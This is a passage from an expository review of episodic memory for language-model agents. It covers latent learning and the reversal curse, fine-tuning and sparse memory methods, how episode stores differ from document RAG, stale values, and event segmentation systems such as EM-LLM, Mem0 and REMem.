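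Later experiments with rats led to a change in the theory. Rats took several weeks to learn that each of six flavours marked a different food location in an arena. They then learned two new flavour-location pairs in one trial each, and still remembered them after surgeons removed the hippocampus two days later. Rats in an unfamiliar arena did not learn new pairs this quickly. Similarly, a simulated network already trained on facts about animals quickly learned about a new bird that flies, but needed slow, mixed training to learn about one that swims and cannot fly. Kumaran and colleagues concluded that the cortex can learn quickly when new information fits existing knowledge, and that interference is mainly a danger when the two conflict. If language models are similar, exceptions will be especially hard to train into them. The billing agent's most useful memory is an exception, because an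 accounting rule made the obvious fix fail.

Engineers have used replay too. In comments that R&D World published, Kumaran said that the theory had inspired parts of the DeepMind networks that learned to play computer games such as Space Invaders. Those networks stored recent episodes of play in a buffer and trained on them in mixed order, so that no single run dominated what they learned. Replay also reduces forgetting in language models. But *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model has to replay more and more material as its experience grows. Today's models also go through several kinds of training, and replay has to preserve the results of all of them.

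### Information a model has learned but cannot use

Even if a model forgot nothing, it could still fail to use what it had learned. Berglund and colleagues found that a language model trained on "X is Y's son" can fail to work out that Y is X's parent, a problem they called the reversal curse. Models make the same inference easily when the original sentence is in the context window.

Lampinen and colleagues treat the reversal curse as one example of a wider failure of latent learning, which is learning information that is irrelevant to the present task but might be useful for a different, later one. The idea comes from rat experiments that Blodgett began in 1929 and Tolman later developed. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed in a maze. When the experimenters returned them to the maze hungry or thirsty, they rushed to the right place. Damage to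 the hippocampus and nearby areas impaired latent learning in some experiments but not in others, so latent learning probably depends only partly on the hippocampus.

To state the claim more exactly, let x be a text, t a question about it, and f(x, t) the correct answer. A model trains on all three together. Suppose it has learned from other examples how to answer a different kind of question, t′, and could give the answer f(x, t′) if x were in its context window. Lampinen and colleagues predict that training on x with question t will not, in general, enable the model to answer t′ once x is gone. They illustrate this with four conditions, for a model that has trained only on the forward question about Plato and Aristotle:

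| Condition | Text in the window | Question | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, with context | "Plato taught Aristotle" | Who did Plato teach? | Correct |
| Forward, without context | None | Who did Plato teach? | Correct |
| Reversed, with context | "Plato taught Aristotle" | Who taught Aristotle? | Correct |
| Reversed, without context | None | Who taught Aristotle? | Usually wrong |

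A model with these results could recall the fact and could reverse a relation, but could not reverse that fact from its weights alone. Retrieval would help by putting the sentence back in the context window, which turns the last condition into the one above it.

### Four tests of latent learning

Lampinen and colleagues trained models from scratch, mostly on invented material, so they knew exactly what each model had been trained on. One test used 4,096 codebooks, each pairing 40 input symbols with symbols from a set of 128. For every codebook, the training data included its definition, 64 examples of encoding a message, and 64 examples that gave the definition and the encoding together. In some codebooks, certain pairs appeared in the definition but never in an encoded message. The models then had to encode messages made entirely of the input symbols from those pairs, without being given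 the definition again.

The models could recite the definitions, including the unused pairs. They could also encode the unused symbols when the definition was in the context window, and encode new messages in the symbols they had practised. But they scored close to zero when they had to encode the unused symbols from memory.

Another test used invented facts such as "dax are fiercer than fep", which implies that fep are meeker than dax. The 20,000 facts covered 1,000 entities and 20 kinds of relation. The models trained on all of these facts and on 19,800 of their reversals, but again scored close to zero when they had to produce the remaining 200 reversals.

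Lampinen and colleagues then gave a second set of models an oracle, a retrieval process set up to find a relevant document every time. In these two tests, the oracle put that document in the context window along with some irrelevant ones, during both training and testing. The models with retrieval solved both tests. The researchers also checked whether the extra text had simply given these models more training. Larger training batches did not help models without retrieval, even when they learned from the additional text, and retrieving only irrelevant documents did not help in the reversal test, so the improvement came from the relevant document.

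The gains from retrieval were smaller in a test with more natural sentences about 1,100 entities, drawn from 11,000 documents. The models chose among 64 answers to questions that reworded a fact, reversed it, or combined two facts. Some questions required them to infer a category's properties when training had told them only which larger category it belonged to. In one version, related things shared many properties, and even models without retrieval did fairly well on reversals. A model that has seen many winged birds can guess that eagles have wings without retrieving anything. With most of these clues removed, models with and without retrieval both did worse, and the advantage of retrieval was clearer but still limited.

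The last test was closest to the original rat experiments. An agent moved through mazes of small rooms, seeing only the five-by-five square of cells around it. It practised finding 15 of the 20 objects in each maze and often passed the other five, which became its goals in the test. Lampinen and colleagues ran one version with 3,072 mazes, in which the agent learned from rewards, and another with 100 mazes, in which it learned by copying the best routes. In both versions, retrieval helped agents find the five unpractised objects, but they still found these much less often than the practised ones. Agents without retrieval sometimes found the unpractised objects too, because exploring a maze can lead to an object by luck.

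Retrieval also helped little unless the models had learned to use text in the context window. In the original reversal training, one sequence in eight stated a relation in both directions, which gave the models practice at reversing something they had just read. Without those sequences, models with the oracle answered only about 12% of the reversal questions correctly. A similar change reduced the codebook score to about 6%. Large language models get a lot of this practice from ordinary text, so the problem is probably less severe for them.

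### How far these results support episodic memory

The oracle removed one of the hardest parts of remembering, finding the right memory. In the maze version that used copied routes, it supplied only records from the same maze that featured the target object and began at or near the agent's current position. The billing agent, by contrast, would have to work out for itself that a refund crash resembled an old renewal crash. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately avoided this problem. Their experiments show what a model could do with the right record, but a real search will sometimes return the wrong one.

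Models can also draw some new conclusions from their weights alone. Berglund and colleagues had earlier trained a model on separate documents stating that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When prompted to respond as Latent AI's chatbot, the model could answer in German. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that it followed a chain of associations, as their own models did with the birds, and note that success rates in such studies are usually low. They do not claim to know exactly where this ability ends, but expect it to depend on how varied the training data is. Their own models were small and trained mostly on artificial data, so the near-zero scores may not carry over to a large model trained on the same fact in many forms.

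Data augmentation is an alternative. Before training, software adds conclusions that the original text only implies, such as "Aristotle's teacher was Plato", to the training data. The model can then answer the reversed question from its weights, without a search. This takes more computation during training, and somebody has to guess which conclusions will matter later. For the billing agent, a developer might generate questions about leap years but not about which other parts of the program depend on the accounting rule. An episode store would keep the failed tests that revealed the rule, so the agent could look them up if that question came up. Lampinen and colleagues expect the two methods to work best together but did not compare them in an experiment.

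Lampinen and colleagues' argument also applies to text other than episodes. The models retrieved documents in three of the four tests, and the researchers accept that at one level they have only restated that RAG is useful. Keeping the full text of a manual or an agent's own history helps because nobody has to decide in advance what it will be used for. However, the agent's history is likely to be the only record of what it tried last month.

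### Methods that write experience into the weights

The most direct way to add new experience to a model after its main training is fine-tuning, which continues training on new examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA, a method that needs fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. It usually causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but the model also learns less.

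Lin and colleagues measured the forgetting in a small model with 1.3 billion parameters. They taught it 1,000 facts, one at a time, from a set of trivia questions called TriviaQA, then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a different set of general questions. Its score, which measured how closely the words of its answers matched the correct ones, fell by 89% after full fine-tuning and by 71% after LoRA. The model was already poor at these questions, scoring about 0.14 out of 1 before the training, so both drops are from a low starting score.

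Knowledge editing makes a narrower change. Software finds the weights that most affect a fact and calculates a change that produces the new answer while disturbing other answers as little as possible. This could replace the name of a company's chief executive, for example. A repair is harder to add this way because it consists of many linked details. When Pink and colleagues graded memory methods against their five properties, they were unsure whether an edited model could reason about the new information, or whether editing could store a particular event.

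Context distillation moves information from the context window to the weights. The model first answers questions with a text in the window, and training then adjusts the weights until it gives similar answers without the text. Pink and colleagues found that this method can store particular events and let the model reason about them, but that, like other methods that change the weights, it falls short on learning from a single exposure and on binding events to their context. What the model retains presumably also depends on the questions it practised, so distillation could have the same problem as augmentation when a later question is unexpected.

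Some designs change weights as the model processes text. Titans, which Google researchers described at the end of 2024, adds a memory module that is a small network. As text comes in, the module predicts the value that belongs with each key. A large error indicates surprising input and causes a large change to the module's weights, while gradual decay weakens older content to make room. The module can therefore retain information from text that ordinary attention no longer covers. Pink and colleagues object that such modules have limited capacity, still forget eventually over very long texts, and make the model slower to run.

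### Changing only a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues tried to reduce forgetting by limiting how many weights each new fact could change. They replaced one layer of their model with a memory layer of a million slots, each with a key and a value. For each piece of text, the layer runs four lookups in parallel. Each lookup works like attention but combines only the values of the 32 slots whose keys match best. The keys and values are weights, so they persist between sessions, unlike those in attention.

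Training all the slots that a fact activates still causes a lot of forgetting, because some of them also help with grammar or general knowledge. Sparse memory fine-tuning changes only the slots that are unusually active for the new material. Lin and colleagues score each slot with a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

score = (slot's share of all uses in this batch) × log((B + 1) / (b + 1))

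A batch is the group of texts that the model trains on in one step. B is the number of comparison batches, and b is the number of those batches that use the slot. Lin and colleagues took 1,000 comparison batches from ordinary training text. If all of them use a slot, the logarithm is log(1), or 0, so the slot scores 0 however active it is. If only nine use it, the logarithm is about 4.6, and a slot with 1% of the uses in the current batch would score about 0.046. Training changes the values in the highest-scoring slots and leaves everything else unchanged.

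Changing 500 slots at a time was enough to teach the model the trivia facts. It learned at least as much as with the other methods, and its score on NaturalQuestions fell by only 11%. When Lin and colleagues chose slots by activity alone, without the comparison with ordinary text, the model learned about as much but forgot more. They also taught the model 1,824 Wikipedia passages, one after another, and tested it on 100 questions about them. Full fine-tuning and LoRA could match the new method on those questions, but the model lost more of its other abilities.

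Lin and colleagues chose the best optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, for each method. Sparse fine-tuning therefore used a different one from the other methods, which made the comparison slightly uneven. With sparse fine-tuning's optimiser, full fine-tuning reached at most 0.65 on the new facts and then scored only 0.01 on NaturalQuestions, while LoRA reached 0.58 and scored 0.09. Sparse fine-tuning scored above 0.7 on the new facts, so the optimiser does not explain its advantage.

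*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to add memory layers to language models after their main training. On TriviaQA and SimpleQA, two sets of factual questions, the models adapted quickly and forgot little. Full fine-tuning taught them less and severely damaged their performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The paper also tests a different way of scoring memory slots, based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. This method preserved more old knowledge when the new material gave a weak training signal, but the balance between learning and forgetting varied with the task.

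Neither study tested memory for events. In the trivia experiment, Lin and colleagues filled each batch of 64 with different wordings of one fact, and some facts appeared in both directions. One wording said that the first American-born winner of golf's British Open was Walter Hagen, while another began with Hagen and described his victory. This is a form of data augmentation, so we cannot tell from the results whether the model could have reversed a fact it had seen in only one direction. A model trained this way may also know a fact without any record of when or from whom it learned it. A developer who later found that the fact was wrong could not simply delete it, as they could delete an entry from an external store.

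Lin and colleagues accept that RAG is the natural way to supply facts today. They want to change weights because they hope agents will improve at skills such as coding with experience, and because they doubt that retrieval suits tasks where it is hard to know what to search for. Their experiments covered only facts. Pink and colleagues propose combining the two approaches in a way that resembles complementary learning systems theory. An agent would save each episode in an external store immediately, then periodically train on the accumulated episodes to build general knowledge and skills. The billing agent could look up last month's repair the day after it happened, and its weights would need to change only after many such repairs.

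## How an episode store differs from document retrieval

An agent that looks up its record of last month's repair does much the same thing as a chatbot that looks up a page of a manual. Both search text outside the model and paste what they find into the context window. Researchers therefore disagree about whether episodic memory is a separate idea or just RAG over a different collection.

### The steps of RAG

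In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named RAG and used it to answer questions using Wikipedia. Before anyone asked a question, software split every article in a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 100-word passages, 21 million in all. A neural network computed an embedding for each passage, and the software arranged the embeddings in an index, which finds close matches quickly without checking every passage.

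When a question arrived, a second network computed an embedding for it. The software then gave each passage a matching score, calculated from the two embeddings as in Hopfield's network. It took the passages with the highest scores, usually five or ten, and joined each one to the question. A language model then wrote the answer from the combined text. In one version, the model considered each passage separately and the software combined the results:

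p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

The first factor is the passage's weight after softmax, and the second is the probability of the answer given that passage. Suppose two passages have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the probability of the answer "Lima" is 0.8 given the first and 0.1 given the second. The total probability of "Lima" is then (0.7 × 0.8) + (0.3 × 0.1), or 0.59. Most systems today skip this sum and put all the passages in the context window together.

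RAG gave exactly the right answer to 44.5% of the questions in NaturalQuestions. The best model without retrieval reached 36.6%, although it had 11 billion parameters and the model that wrote RAG's answers had 400 million.

RAG also made knowledge easy to replace. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 positions, such as president of Peru, that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. The system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with a 2016 copy of Wikipedia, and 68% of the 2018 leaders with a 2018 copy. With the wrong year's copy, it scored 12% or less. The researchers updated the system's knowledge by swapping the copies, without retraining the model. Each copy described the world at one date. If they had put both in a single index, the system would often have had to choose between two pages with almost the same text and different names.

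### The added write step

Document RAG, which searches a collection that other people wrote, is finished once the model has answered. An agent with an episode store also writes something down. Nguyen, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *ByteRover*, which describes their company's memory software, express this as a loop:

output = LLM(query, Retrieve(query, M))

M_next = Update(M, query, output)

M is the current store, and M_next is the store that the next query will search. The first line also describes RAG, but for document RAG the second line would be M_next = M, because answering a question doesn't change the collection. Nguyen and colleagues build on *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026), which defines this kind of memory as "persistent, writable memory" that affects the agent through retrieval without changing the weights.

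When the renewal crash arrives, the billing agent's store is empty, so retrieval returns nothing and the model works from its weights and the code in its context. The update then adds a record of the repair. When the refund crash arrives a month later, the search finds that record, and the agent doesn't try 1 March. The next update adds the refund repair, so the agent could draw on both records if a third crash occurred.

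Taken literally, though, the second line would omit the test results, the most useful part of the record, because they come after the agent's output, which is a patch. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader formula, in which software can also store tool outputs, the agent's reasoning and feedback from the environment. It divides the update into two steps. Formation turns this material into candidate entries, and evolution fits them into the store, for example by merging duplicates or settling conflicts.

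Either step can be minimal. If software simply appends everything to a log and searches the log, the agent is using raw-history RAG, which is RAG over the unedited record of its own past interactions. A memory system does more, by extracting, organising, updating or deleting entries. Both count as episode stores, and both differ from document RAG in several ways:

| | Document RAG | Episode store |
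|---|---|---|
| Who writes the content | Other people, such as encyclopedia editors or technical writers | The system, from its own work and conversations |
| When they write it | Before the question, on the authors' schedule | During a task or soon after it |
| Time, source and outcome | Often a source, sometimes a date, rarely the outcome of an action | All three, if the software records them |
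| Replacing old entries | An editor or operator replaces the old version | Old and new entries sit side by side unless the software marks, overwrites or deletes one |
| Effect of the system's own behaviour | None | Each action can add or change entries |

These are typical cases, with exceptions. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents with a "fixed, read-only episodic memory", which in the main experiments held the trajectories of scripted experts. The entries describe particular attempts at a task, but the agents did not make those attempts and cannot add their own. Conversely, a company wiki is a document collection, but it may change every day, and an agent with permission could edit it.

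An agent's episode store depends on what the agent has done, whereas Wikipedia contains the same pages however well a RAG system answers. If the billing agent had tried 28 February first, it would have no record that 1 March fails the accounting tests.

### When a value changes

Suppose that on 3 March a research group tells its assistant to count a result as significant when p < 0.05. (The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect.) On 14 April the group tightens the threshold to p < 0.001. In May somebody asks for the current threshold, and the store contains these two entries:

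- The significance threshold is p < 0.05.
- The significance threshold is p < 0.001.

Both sentences match the question about equally well. If the first scores 0.82 and the second 0.81, the search puts the old value on top. Another group might have started at 0.001 and later relaxed the threshold to 0.05. Its store would contain the same two sentences, with the same embeddings and scores, so the search would rank them in the same order, but this time the top result would be correct. A better embedding model would not help, because nothing in the text distinguishes the two groups.

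A search for the five best entries would return both, and the model would have to choose between them. That is easy if each entry has a date. Wording such as "we changed the threshold from 0.05 to 0.001" can also help, but without such clues the model can only guess.

An outdated entry can do harm even when the current one ranks first. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) used 892 real facts that had changed over time, such as which team a player belongs to. One store kept every version, and another used a policy to decide which versions to keep. Both stores ranked the same statement first for every test question. Yet when the entries had no dates, one model's accuracy differed between the stores by 29.5 percentage points and another's by 65.6. The difference must therefore have come from the other entries in the context window.

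Software could instead check for a conflict when it writes the second entry, but similarity is a poor guide here too. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) gives the example of a service that moves from port 8000 to port 8080. Changing one number alters a sentence less than rephrasing it does, so contradictions were on average closer to the original entry than rephrased duplicates were. No similarity cut-off could separate the two with a precision above 0.67, so even at the best setting, about a third of the flagged entries would have been mistakes. Sorting by date is another possible remedy, but *When Old Facts Return* (2026) points out that it can rank recent entries above relevant ones.

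Once the software recognises that a value has changed, it needs a rule for handling the old one. ByteRover lets the agent update, merge or delete entries, and each change includes a reason. *REMem* (Shu, Jonnalagedda et al., 2026) keeps contradictory entries and attaches start and end times to facts where possible. Overwriting is simpler and gives the right threshold in May. But if a reviewer later asks which threshold the group used for its March analysis, a store that kept only the latest value will no longer contain it.

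### A test with questions about the past and the present

Milosevic (2026), in *Episodic-Semantic Memory Architecture for Long-Horizon Scientific Agents*, tested RAG on simulated research conversations in which settings such as significance thresholds changed. According to the paper's text, RAG correctly answered 80% to 85% of questions about the past and none about the current state. In the results tables, scores across six models ranged somewhat more widely, from 60% to 85% on the past and from 0% to 10% on the current state. With GPT-4o, RAG scored 75% on one set of questions about the past and 80% on another.

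Milosevic's own system had nearly the opposite pattern. It always gives the model the last ten messages word for word, along with a profile in which a second model replaces old values with new ones. It scored 65% to 90% on the current state but only 25% to 50% on the past, as one would expect if the profile had lost many of the earlier values.

The baseline in this study was raw-history RAG, meaning it searched the conversation itself. Software split the conversation into chunks of 500 tokens, the word fragments that language models read, and gave the model the five chunks most similar to the question. The paper doesn't mention timestamps on the chunks. RAG also didn't get the last ten messages. The other system always had them, and they may have answered some questions about the current state without any search. Giving RAG the same ten messages or dating each chunk would have made the comparison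 fairer.

A score of zero is also odd. Milosevic attributes it to RAG picking arbitrarily among similar chunks, but an arbitrary choice should sometimes be right. In the paper's example, the threshold changes to p < 0.001 at message 115. If messages averaged 12 to 15 tokens, as in the paper's other simulations, 115 of them would fill only three or four chunks, and a search for the best five would return the whole conversation. If the test conversations were that short, the model had the current value in its context and still answered wrongly, perhaps because the chunks were out of order.

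The study was also small. The scores imply about 20 questions of each type, and zero correct out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. Other language models generated the conversations, and a program marked an answer correct only if it contained the expected text. This method could reject correct answers that were worded differently, but it applied to both systems, so it is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The study is reasonable evidence that undated search handles changing values badly, but it did not test RAG with dates.

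### Whether episodic memory is a kind of RAG

Pink and colleagues treat RAG as a partial solution. Their full grades on the five properties include a separate mark for cases they found unclear:

| Method | Long-term storage | Explicit reasoning | Single exposure | Instance-specific | Bound context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed attention memory | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| State-space models | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
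| RAG | yes | yes | unclear | unclear | no |
| GraphRAG | yes | yes | unclear | unclear | unclear |
| Efficient fine-tuning | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Knowledge editing | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no |
| Context distillation | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

The first two methods extend the context window, either by compressing attention keys and values or by keeping a running summary of fixed size. RAG fails on bound context because simple versions embed chunks of text with little information about where they came from. GraphRAG stores explicit links between entries, such as who works for whom, but its graphs usually contain only a few kinds of link. The "unclear" marks for single exposure partly reflect a lack of tests. At least one grade is debatable, since the paper's text credits knowledge editing with learning from a single instance and the table does not.

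Shu and colleagues similarly complain that RAG works "in a de-contextualized manner", cut off from time and place. Their system, REMem, therefore turns each conversation into short, dated summaries of events and replaces words such as "yesterday" with the actual date. The agent can limit a search to a range of dates, read the results and search again.

Both criticisms apply to RAG as people usually build it. An engineer could add a date, a source and an outcome to every chunk, and Pink and colleagues suggest a "RAG-like database" with added context as a straightforward way to store episodes. They also consider the objection that such a database would make a separate concept of episodic memory unnecessary. They reply that the database would be expensive to keep and would need some way to forget, and that an agent should also move what it learns into its weights. This reply supports consolidation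 but doesn't show whether a well-designed RAG store could bind events to their context.

Other researchers say the difference is mainly in what is stored. *CLAG* (2026) replaces RAG's knowledge base with an agent's memory of its interactions, but adds that standard RAG cannot reorganise its collection in response to experience. *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026) classifies memories by whether they draw on training data, the agent's experience or external data, and calls the last kind RAG. Hu and colleagues accept that RAG and agent memory share techniques, but associate RAG with static knowledge and agent memory with a store that keeps changing.

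Lampinen and colleagues concede that their case for episodic memory is partly a case for RAG, but they add an account of what retrieval makes possible. In many RAG studies, the retrieved passage may contain the answer word for word, so training on the passage could work just as well. Training would not work as well for their own tests, which required answers that were only implied.

*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) argues that neither an episode store nor document retrieval is memory in the full sense. An agent that has saved thousands of notes about its mistakes still runs the same model in every session, so the model has learned nothing from them. By this standard, adding dates to the notes doesn't make them memory. The paper still considers external stores the right choice for products, because people can inspect their contents and reverse changes.

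Episode stores and document collections can use the same basic search. If Lewis and colleagues had indexed the billing agent's trajectories instead of Wikipedia, their system would have searched them with the same steps, and the result would have been a read-only episodic memory. If the billing company put a manual in the agent's store, the agent could use it for document RAG. Date filters and repeated searches change the retrieval mechanism, but they aren't specific to episodic memory, since they would be just as useful for a newspaper archive.

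An entry is episodic because of its content. The write policy keeps the store up to date with the agent's experience by determining what the agent records and what happens to older entries. To answer the research group's question about its threshold, the entry must include the date, the policy must preserve it, and the search must either use it or pass it to the model.

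## Writing: how experience is cut into episodes and stored

An agent's log is continuous text, so its designers need a rule for where an episode begins and ends. If software cuts the billing agent's log every 500 tokens, as Milosevic's software did with conversations, the patch that moved the renewal to 1 March could end up in one chunk and the two failed tests in the next. A search that found only the first chunk would return the patch with no sign that it had failed. Storing a whole month's work as one entry would keep the patch and the tests together, but make them hard to find among everything else the agent did.

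### How people and language models divide a story

People divide their experience into events, such as a train ride or a visit to a restaurant. One theory is that they can predict fairly well what comes next during an event, and infer that a new event has begun when those predictions fail. For example, people expect somebody to ask for their ticket on a train, but they would be surprised if a waiter asked for it in a restaurant.

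Psychologists measure how people divide experience into events by having them press a key whenever they think one event has ended and another has begun. When 205 people listened to a seven-and-a-half-minute story called "Pieman", some marked only three boundaries and others marked 86, but their key presses clustered at 19 points. In *Large language models can segment narrative events similarly to humans*, Michelmann, Norman and colleagues (2023) treated these points as the consensus. They then told GPT-3, an early large language model, to copy the story word for word and start a new line whenever one event ended and another began.

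GPT-3 marked 23 boundaries in "Pieman". Judging by the published scores, nine of them matched the consensus, about twice as many as random placement would produce. GPT-3 also did better than chance on two longer stories, but it divided them into many more events than people did (88 instead of 43, and 139 instead of 30). Asking it for "long" events reduced its counts to 59 and 76.

Michelmann and colleagues also report that GPT-3 was closer to the consensus than the average listener, but this result is weaker than the comparison with chance. They scored each segmentation by the share of sentence breaks at which it disagreed with the consensus. For "Pieman", GPT-3 averaged 0.261 and first-time listeners averaged 0.281. The story seems to have about 94 sentence breaks, so a listener who never pressed the key would disagree at only 19 of them and score 0.20, closer to the consensus than either.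 The comparison with chance avoids this problem because it keeps the number of boundaries fixed. GPT-3 could also read ahead before placing a boundary, and the listeners could hear pauses and intonation missing from the text. *Event Segmentation Applications in Large Language Model Enabled Automated Recall Assessments* (2025) applies nearly the same prompt to two newer models, GPT-4 and LLaMA 3.0.

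### EM-LLM: cutting where the text is surprising

GPT-3 had to write out the whole story again to segment it, which would take a lot of computation for a long log. *Human-like Episodic Memory for Infinite Context LLMs* (Fountas, Benfeghoul and colleagues, 2024) introduces EM-LLM, which avoids this by using probabilities that a language model computes anyway. EM-LLM is designed for text that is too long for the context window. The most recent tokens stay in the window, along with the first 128, which help keep attention stable. When other tokens leave the window, EM-LLM saves their attention keys and values, grouped into events.

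A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The surprise of the token that actually comes next is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprise. EM-LLM marks a possible boundary at token xₜ when

−log P(xₜ | earlier tokens) > μ + γσ

Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of surprise over a window of recent tokens, and γ is a number that the engineer chooses. If μ is 2, σ is 1.5 and γ is 1, the threshold is 3.5. Suppose that after the words "all tests" in the billing agent's log, the model gives "passed" a probability of 0.6 and "failed" a probability of 0.02. "Passed" would have a surprise of 0.51 and continue the event, while "failed" would have a surprise of 3.91 and might start a new one. In a passage full of unpredictable error codes, μ might be 4, which would raise the threshold to 5.5, and "failed" would not start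 a new event.

The example also shows a weakness of the method. The agent needs to remember an unexpected failure together with the patch that caused it, but splitting episodes at surprising events separates the two.

EM-LLM next adjusts the boundaries so that each event contains tokens with similar keys. For every pair of tokens i and j, it computes a similarity Aᵢⱼ, which is the matching score of their keys. It then tries each position between the previous boundary and the current one, so a boundary can move earlier but not later. In the version that worked best, it picks the position with the highest modularity, a measure of how well a network divides into groups. Apart from a constant factor, modularity is

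Σ (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ / 2m), summed over pairs of tokens in the same event

where kᵢ is the total similarity of token i to all the tokens, and m is the total similarity in the network. The subtracted term is the similarity that two tokens would have by chance, given how similar each is to everything else. A pair therefore raises the score only if its tokens are more alike than expected.

To retrieve events, the model compares its current query with a few representative tokens from each event and brings back the best matches, along with their neighbours in the original text. Similarly, when people recall a list, remembering one item often brings to mind the items next to it, especially the one that followed. Retrieving neighbours could make up for the billing agent's bad cut, since finding the patch would also bring back the failed tests. Each layer of the model runs its own search, so different layers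 can retrieve different events.

The fairest test of the segmentation is a comparison with InfLLM, a similar system that cuts text into fixed-size blocks. On LongBench, a set of long-text tasks, EM-LLM raised the average scores of five models by only 0.2 to 1.8 points, even though Fountas and colleagues reported the best version for each model. Results on individual tasks varied widely. One model's score for finding a particular passage rose from 64 to about 85, while another's score for finding numbers in a long list fell from 24 to 17.

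EM-LLM had a much larger advantage over RAG, scoring 30.5% higher on LongBench with one model. Fountas and colleagues attribute this to searching at every layer instead of once, so the gain is not evidence that event boundaries help. EM-LLM also retrieved a planted password from 10 million tokens of text, but that is much easier than recalling how a repair went.

In three podcasts, boundaries based on surprise were closer to human boundaries than evenly spaced ones were. However, EM-LLM's events may be much smaller than what people would call an event. One comparison set γ to 0.001, which made the surprise threshold almost equal to the recent average. Any token with above-average surprise could then begin a new event, so many events would be only a few words long.

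### What to store

Once software has chosen an episode's boundaries, it can store the episode in several forms, and most of them leave something out:

| Form | Record of the renewal repair | What is lost | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | The log, with each patch and test result | Only what the log never contained | Long entries fill the context window |
| Cached model states | Keys and values for each token in the log | People and other models cannot read them | A lot of storage for each token |
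| Extracted facts | "Renewals must fall in the month of purchase" | Often the occasion, the order of events and the reasons | Model calls for each exchange |
| Summary | "Used 28 February after 1 March failed two tests" | Code, error messages and exact wording | A model call for each episode |
| Event graph | Linked entries for the agent, the patch, the tests and the date | Details that do not fit the graph's links | Model calls to extract entries and match names |
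| Memory matrix | Small changes across a table of numbers | Exact text, order and source | Training a model to use the matrix |

EM-LLM stores cached states so that the model doesn't have to process old text again, but these states are far larger than the text. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, one of the models in its tests, each of the 32 layers stores eight keys and eight values per token, and each key or value contains 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, that comes to about 128 kilobytes per token, while the text of an English token takes about four bytes.

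### Extracting facts: Mem0

Mem0, a widely used memory system, stores short facts. As Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe it, the system runs after each pair of messages, usually one from the user and one from the assistant. A language model receives the new pair, the ten messages before it and a summary of the conversation so far, and lists the facts worth keeping. For each fact, the software finds the ten most similar memories in the store. The model then chooses one of four operations:

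- ADD creates a new memory if the store has no equivalent.
- UPDATE adds detail to an existing memory.
- DELETE removes a memory that the new fact contradicts.
- NOOP leaves the store unchanged.

When the research group tightens its significance threshold, the model should delete the old value, so the store can no longer be used to answer questions about the March analysis. A second version of Mem0 stores facts as links in a graph and keeps the history by marking outdated links as invalid instead of deleting them.

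In April 2026, the company behind Mem0 released a new algorithm that only adds memories and never overwrites or deletes them. Mem0's *the token efficient memory algorithm* explains that overwriting had sometimes erased key information from the original fact, and deleting had sometimes removed information that would matter later. The old method also needed a second model call to compare new facts with old ones. An independent review of the public code in May 2026, titled *Mem0*, found that it now only adds records.

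Mem0 reports that the new algorithm scored about 20 points higher than the old one on LoCoMo, a set of questions about ten long conversations. The company ran these tests on its own paid platform and changed the search method at the same time, so the gain may not come from keeping old facts. If a store only grows, the search and the model must also identify which value is current.

A system that only adds memories and never deletes them still loses whatever extraction leaves out. In Shu and colleagues' tests, the original open-source version of Mem0 scored lower on LoCoMo than a plain search of the conversations.

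### Storing events with times and participants

REMem, Shu and colleagues' own system, stores each event both as the short, dated summary, which they call a gist, and as a set of facts, dated where possible. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as "research group, uses threshold, p < 0.001". REMem links each gist to the people and things in the facts from the same passage, and to other gists with similar meanings. A search that finds the research group can then follow these links to the gist for the day it changed its threshold.

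Shu and colleagues report that REMem beat earlier methods by 3.4 percentage points on recollection (recalling an event and its details) and by 13.4 points on reasoning across several events. The larger gain on reasoning is plausible because questions about order or duration are easier when the store has explicit dates. On Test of Time, a set of questions about when things happened, REMem gave exactly the right answer 93.1% of the time, compared with 70.3% for the best plain search. But REMem also lets the model search repeatedly and filter by date, so these results do not separate the benefit of the storage format from the benefit of the search.

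*CAST* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws on drama theory to cut conversations into scenes. It compares the time, place and topic of each message and its immediate neighbours with those of the current scene. If at least two of the three are close enough, the message joins the scene. Otherwise, a new scene begins. A conversation that moves from the kitchen to the car can therefore remain one scene if the topic stays the same and little time has passed. This rule is easier to inspect than a surprise threshold. However, an agent that works only on code has no physical place, so its designers would need a substitute, such as the file it is editing.

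CAST also builds a profile of each person, listing the scenes they appear in. It labels people who speak in a scene as main characters and people who are only mentioned as supporting characters. So someone whose resignation is the subject of a whole conversation would be a supporting character if they don't speak in it. Ma and colleagues report that CAST outperforms other methods by an average of about 8% in word overlap with the correct answers and 10% in accuracy as judged by a language model. The scenes can't account for all of this improvement, because CAST uses them only to reorder results that a separate search for facts has already found.

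Sometimes a text never states an event's time or place. *Beyond Fact Retrieval* (Rajesh, Holur and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a story in which an unnamed man walks into the Metropolitan Museum of Art. A clock reminds him that it is 22 September 2026, and he later listens to Carter Stewart explain statistical analysis. The story never states where Stewart was or when, but a reader can infer that he was in the same place as his listener.

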